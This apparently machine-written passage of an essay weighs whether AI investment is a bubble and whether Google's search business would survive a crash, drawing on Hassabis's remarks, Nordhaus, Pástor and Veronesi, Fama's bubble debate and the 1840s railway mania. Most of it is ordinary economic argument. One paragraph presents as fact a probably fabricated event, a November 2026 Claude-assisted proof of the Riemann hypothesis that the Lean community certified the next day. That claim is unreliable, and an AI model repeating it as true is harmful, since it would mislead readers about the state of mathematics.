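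Displacement mattered more after the bust than during it. It ruined none of the eight companies during the bust, because customers usually abandon an old product over many years. But internet technology was replacing the telephone switches that Lucent and Nortel had sold for decades, so when telephone companies began to spend again, they had less reason to buy the old equipment. Google would face the equivalent if it survived a burst and then found that people had taken their questions to another company's chatbot.

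### Can eight cases tell us much?

These eight companies are not a random sample. All of them went through the same bust, and six sold telephone service or the equipment behind it. The likely causes also tend to occur together. Lucent, for instance, both lent to its customers and depended on the boom for sales, so its history can't show how it would have done with only one of those problems. With so few companies and so many possible causes, it is easy to find an explanation that fits every case.

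Memory also biases the choice of examples. People asking what might happen to Google think of Microsoft and Amazon because both are still among the world's largest companies. Few now think of Nortel, which in 2000 made up more than a third of the value of Canada's main share index and looked like one of the safest ways to invest in the internet. Spectacular failures such as Marconi are well remembered too. The companies most likely to be forgotten are those that had a few bad years and carried on, and they may have been the most common.

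The eight cases therefore can't be used to estimate the odds that Google would survive a burst. But France Telecom's rescue is enough to disprove the general rule that steady profits from an old business protect a company, even one that has promised too much of its future income to others.

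## Can AI be the most transformative technology and still be in a bubble?

In the Davos interview, Hassabis called parts of AI investment "bubble-like" and AI itself "the most transformative technology probably ever invented". These statements are consistent because a technology can change how everyone works and still earn investors less than they paid for their share of the profits.

Hassabis isn't unusual in holding both views. Thornhill (2025) reports in *AI's double bubble trouble* that Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, expected AI to transform the economy but also thought there was a bubble in which "a lot of people will lose a lot of money".

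### Value created and value kept

Suppose a new AI program does the bookkeeping for a million small firms. It saves each firm $1,000 a year and costs $200 a year per firm to run. The company that invented it charges each firm $600 a year, so it makes a profit of $400 million a year. Investors expect this profit to last and pay 20 times the yearly amount, or $8 billion, for the company's shares.

Competitors then copy the program, and the price falls to $220. The whole industry now makes $20 million a year, and at the same multiple it is worth $400 million. Anyone who bought at $8 billion has lost at least 95%, though the program works as well as ever. Each customer now gains $780 a year, up from $400.

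Lower prices would probably attract more customers, but not enough for the early investors to recover their money. If five million firms signed up, the program would create five times as much value as before. The industry would make $100 million a year and be worth $2 billion, only a quarter of what investors had paid for the first company.

Yale economist William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel Prize, estimated in 2004 that American companies kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Almost all the rest went to consumers. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, puts the companies' share at 3.7%, possibly from a revised version of the paper, Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005). The title refers to an alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold, but everyone else learns too, so gold becomes cheap.

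Nordhaus was estimating the extra profit from innovation, on top of a normal return on the money invested. AI could therefore repay the cost of its data centres and still disappoint shareholders who bought at prices that assumed much higher profits. But his figure is an average for a whole economy over half a century, and some innovators, including Google, keep far more of the value they create. People search for free, yet Google has made enormous profits from Search because it had few serious rivals.

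Some of the value AI creates can't be sold. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on the day of the release. The proof almost certainly didn't cause the fall, which came at the end of the worst week for AI shares. But the proof gave investors little reason to pay more for Anthropic, because any mathematician can use a theorem for free. Anthropic profits only if the proof persuades more people to pay for Claude.

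### A boom and crash without foolish investors

Competition is one reason shares in a successful technology can fall. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) gives another, which doesn't require investors to have made a mistake.

In their mathematical model, a new technology arrives and nobody knows how much it will raise productivity. A few small firms try it while other firms watch the results. The chance that the whole economy will adopt it is only about 2% at first, so if it fails, most people will hardly notice.

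At this stage, uncertainty makes the small firms' shares more valuable, because growth compounds. A company certain to grow by 10% a year will be 2.6 times as large after ten years. One with an equal chance of growing by 20% a year or not at all will be 3.6 times as large on average.

If the technology does well, investors expect higher profits and share prices rise. But wide adoption also becomes more likely, and once the whole economy depends on the technology, its shares would do badly just when investors were losing income elsewhere. Investors demand a higher return for taking that risk, so they pay less for the same expected profit.

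This second effect can outweigh the good news. Suppose investors expect a company to pay out $100 in ten years and want a return of 5% a year. They will pay $61 for it today. If they then expect $130 but want 10% a year, they will pay only $50. The price falls by 18% even though the expected payout has risen by 30%.

Uncertainty used to support the share price, but now reduces it. In Pástor and Veronesi's formula, the size of this effect depends on how much investors dislike risk. At the level of risk aversion they chose, the same amount of uncertainty adds 10% to the share price if the economy rejects the technology and takes 49% off if the economy adopts it.

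The simulation covered 50,000 runs of the model. In the runs that ended with adoption, share prices typically rose and then fell, and the fall lasted five years on average. The pattern looks predictable afterwards because people study the few technologies that succeeded, but investors at the time could not know which those would be.

Pástor and Veronesi found the same pattern in American railway shares before 1857 and in the internet boom. Technology shares reached their low in 2002, just before American productivity growth sped up. However, in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, Campbell and Turner (2010) found little evidence of this mechanism in British railway shares of the 1840s.

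If the model applies to AI, a long fall in AI shares could be a sign that AI is succeeding. The earlier prices would have been reasonable given what investors knew, so the fall would not strictly be the end of a bubble, but shareholders would lose just as much. In the model, established companies' shares also fall as adoption becomes likely, though less steeply.

The economist Carlota Perez thinks investors behave much less rationally. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she describes five technological revolutions since the 1770s, each with two main periods. In the first, investors pour money into the new technology until share prices no longer reflect what companies earn. In the second, after a crash, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy, partly on infrastructure that those investors paid for.

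Perez's theory closely matches Hassabis's view because it treats a crash in the middle of a revolution as normal. But she had only five cases and drew the boundaries between periods knowing how each had turned out. It is much harder to tell during a boom whether a crash is months or years away.

### Can anyone identify a bubble in advance?

The Chicago economist Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize, doubts that anyone can reliably identify a bubble before it bursts. "I want a systematic way of identifying them," he said in a 2016 discussion for Chicago Booth Review. He argued that someone who calls a price rise a bubble should be able to predict that it will end, and said nobody had shown they could. He thought people mostly identified bubbles with hindsight.

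One of Fama's examples was the phrase "irrational exuberance", which people began applying to American shares in December 1996. Prices then doubled. He said the market had never returned to its 1996 level, which is nearly right, because the S&P 500 was below that level for only a few weeks in early 2009.

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) tested Fama's claim in *Bubbles for Fama*, using data on American industries since 1928. They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had returned at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the shares fell by at least 40% within the next two years.

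The probability of a crash rose with the size of the boom, from 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points to 53% at 100 points and 80% at 150 points.

Fama was nevertheless right about average returns. Investors who bought after a sharp rise did about as well as the market over the next two years, because some industries kept rising. Health shares, for example, doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then gained more than 65% a year for three years. The shares that did crash rose another 30% on average beforehand, and peaked about six months after passing the 100% threshold. An investor who correctly predicted a crash could still have lost money by betting on it too early.

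Greenwood and colleagues also found that booms were more likely to crash when prices had become more volatile, when the rise had sped up, when newer firms' shares had risen faster than older firms', and when companies had sold a lot of new shares. In the American data, sales growth did not help distinguish the booms that crashed from those that didn't.

That last result weakens a common defence of AI share prices, that AI companies' revenue is growing very fast. The share sales of 2026, including Alphabet's own and Anthropic's record offering, are also a warning sign. Chip shares doubled in the first half of the year, so they probably passed the study's threshold, which would put the odds of a crash at about even. But these odds are rough because the 40 cases are not independent. Four were parts of the dot-com boom, and many of the others also came in clusters.

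Richard Thaler, Fama's colleague and opponent in the discussion, defined a bubble as a price above any rational valuation. He admitted that this can be tested cleanly only in odd cases. His example was an investment fund that had the ticker symbol CUBA but owned nothing in Cuba. Investors had been paying about $90 for $100 worth of the fund's assets, and the price jumped to $170 when President Obama announced better relations with the country. Nobody can run that test on an AI start-up, because there is no agreed value to compare with its price.

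Engsted (2014), in *Fama on bubbles*, objects that Fama's test would miss some bubbles. In a rational bubble, investors knowingly pay more for an asset than its future income is worth because they expect to sell it for even more. Suppose $10 of a share's price is bubble, investors want a return of 10%, and the bubble has a one-in-five chance of bursting each year. If it survives the year, the $10 must grow to $13.75, because four fifths of $13.75 is $11, which gives investors their 10% on average. Since that is a normal return, the bubble would not show up in past returns.

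Hassabis's remark about seed rounds is therefore a judgement that neither he nor his critics can settle while the boom lasts. He has good grounds for it, because a company with no product gives investors very little on which to base a valuation in the billions. But the existence of a bubble has not been established, and a year of rising prices is not evidence against one.

### The railway boom of the 1840s

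British investors in the 1840s were right that railways would transform the country, but most of them lost money. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) reports that promoters were planning an estimated 1,263 new railways in the autumn of 1845. Railway construction reached 6.7% of Britain's GDP in 1847. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) reports that an index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849.

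The table uses Odlyzko's figures for mileage, revenue per mile and construction cost. The other rows are calculated from them.

| British railways | 1845 | 1850 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles in service | 2,536 | 6,621 | +161% |
| Total revenue | £8.8 million | £13.8 million | +56% |
| Revenue per mile | £3,470 | £2,080 | −40% |
| Yearly revenue per £100 of construction cost | £9.90 | £5.90 | −40% |

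People and businesses spent far more on rail travel and freight in 1850 than in 1845, but the companies had built track much faster than demand grew. New lines also cost more than their promoters had promised. The East Anglian Railway expected to build its line for about £8,800 a mile and take in £1,070 a mile each year. It spent £18,300 a mile, and in 1855 it was still taking in only £687 a mile.

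Competition made things worse for shareholders. Campbell and Turner used old timetables to reconstruct the network, then removed each stretch of line in turn to see whether passengers could still make their journeys by rail. In 1843, 67% of the stretches had no alternative. By 1850, only 18% of those same stretches lacked one. As passengers gained a choice of routes, the companies lost much of their power to set fares.

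Researchers still disagree, 170 years later, about whether investors could have known. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that they had reliable figures showing there would be too little demand for all the new lines. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, replies that they priced the shares sensibly for the dividends they could foresee but could not predict later events. This is the same dispute as Fama's.

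Odlyzko thinks it is easy to argue that the boom benefited the British economy as a whole, and some people now defend the AI boom in the same way. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt told Thornhill that "bubbles are great" because they direct money into new technology and infrastructure.

The historian William Quinn is less enthusiastic, telling Harford that paying for railways through a bubble left Britain with a badly designed network that still causes problems. But Odlyzko told Harford that investors in an earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, eventually profited if they held on to their shares.

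AI investors may not be able to wait that long. Railway track lasts for decades, so a line built too early could still attract passengers later. Thornhill cites an estimate that about a third of AI capital spending goes on short-lived equipment such as Nvidia's chips, which are useful for the most advanced work for only about three years. If demand arrives five years late, the buildings and power connections will still be valuable, but many of the chips will not.

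### Hassabis's own explanation

Hassabis reconciles his two statements by comparing AI to the dot-com era, as he did on CNBC's podcast. He expected a reckoning, after which "the things that are real will survive and flourish", as GMX quotes him. He said the internet was critical in the end, and that some "generational companies" came out of the dot-com years.

Hassabis is claiming that transformative technologies tend to cause bubbles, which goes further than saying that AI can be both transformative and in a bubble. The railways and the internet both support him, as does Perez's history. His expectation that whatever is "real" will survive is less convincing, because a technology can flourish after a crash without the companies that built it. Lucent and Nortel made real equipment that customers used for years, but neither company stayed independent, and shareholders in both lost money.

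When the hosts of Hard Fork asked Hassabis in November 2025 whether there was an AI bubble, he called it "too binary a question", according to New Atlas, and said that only some parts of the industry were probably in one. That is sensible, because seed rounds, chip makers or data centres can be overpriced when the others aren't. Greenwood and colleagues studied industries partly for this reason. They found only three occasions since 1925 when the whole American stock market had returned more than 100% in two years.

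But a bubble in one part of the AI industry can inflate the others. Chip makers and cloud companies get some of their earnings from start-ups spending investors' money, which can make their shares look reasonably priced compared with those earnings.

Hassabis had complained about excess in AI well before Davos, so his criticism did not begin as a response to the prices of 2026. In 2024 he told the Financial Times that money was bringing "hype" and "maybe some grifting" into AI, as it had into cryptocurrency, and that this "clouds the science and the research" (quoted in Sloan, 2024, *Is AI the new crypto?*). He was concerned then about harm to science rather than to investors.

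Funding for a technology can fall quickly, as it did for cryptocurrency. According to Sloan, crypto start-ups raised nearly $50 billion in 2021 and 2022 combined, and less than $10 billion in 2023.

### Would a transformative technology spare Google's old business?

Hassabis's two statements about AI are consistent with each other, but they are harder to reconcile with his claim that Google would be fine. That claim depends on Google's established business sustaining the company if the bubble bursts. The more AI changes, the more likely it is to change how people look for information and how companies advertise to them. Pástor and Veronesi note that some economists attribute stock market falls after major innovations to established firms being unable or unwilling to use the new technology.

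The danger to Google depends on why the bubble bursts. If AI disappoints, people will go on searching much as they do now, and Google's main problem will be data centres it doesn't need. If AI works as well as Hassabis expects but competition drives down its price, Google could earn little from AI and also lose Search users to other companies' cheap AI. Hassabis's views imply this second kind of burst, in which AI keeps improving, and it is the more dangerous one for Search.

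But Google is also a leading AI developer, with its own models and chips. More than a billion people use AI Mode, so many of those who give up ordinary search will move to another Google product. The innovator's dilemma ruins companies that hold back a new technology, which Google no longer does.

Google would also gain as a user of AI. If competition makes AI cheap, everyone who uses it benefits, including Google's engineers and advertisers. A shop that cuts its costs with AI and makes $110 on each sale instead of $100 can pay 10% more for a click. Competition between shops would gradually reduce that extra profit too, but Google would collect some of it first.

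These are strong replies, but the railway boom shows their limits. The established railways of the 1840s were also leaders in the new technology. They built branches and bought other lines to keep competitors out. But too much track was built, and even the well-run railways saw their profits plummet, according to Odlyzko.

Google has an advantage that the older railways lacked, because an AI laboratory that ran out of funding would lose some of its users to Google. When a newer railway went bankrupt, its track remained, and a new owner could keep running trains in competition with the older line. Google's advantage could be temporary, though, because somebody could buy the laboratory's models and equipment cheaply and, with much less investment to recover, charge less than the laboratory did.

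Campbell and Turner don't think the railways' managers were foolish to expand. Each company might have been better off if none had expanded, but once its rivals did, not expanding could have cost it even more. Google may be in the same position. Its spending on AI could be the best choice available and still leave it less profitable than before.
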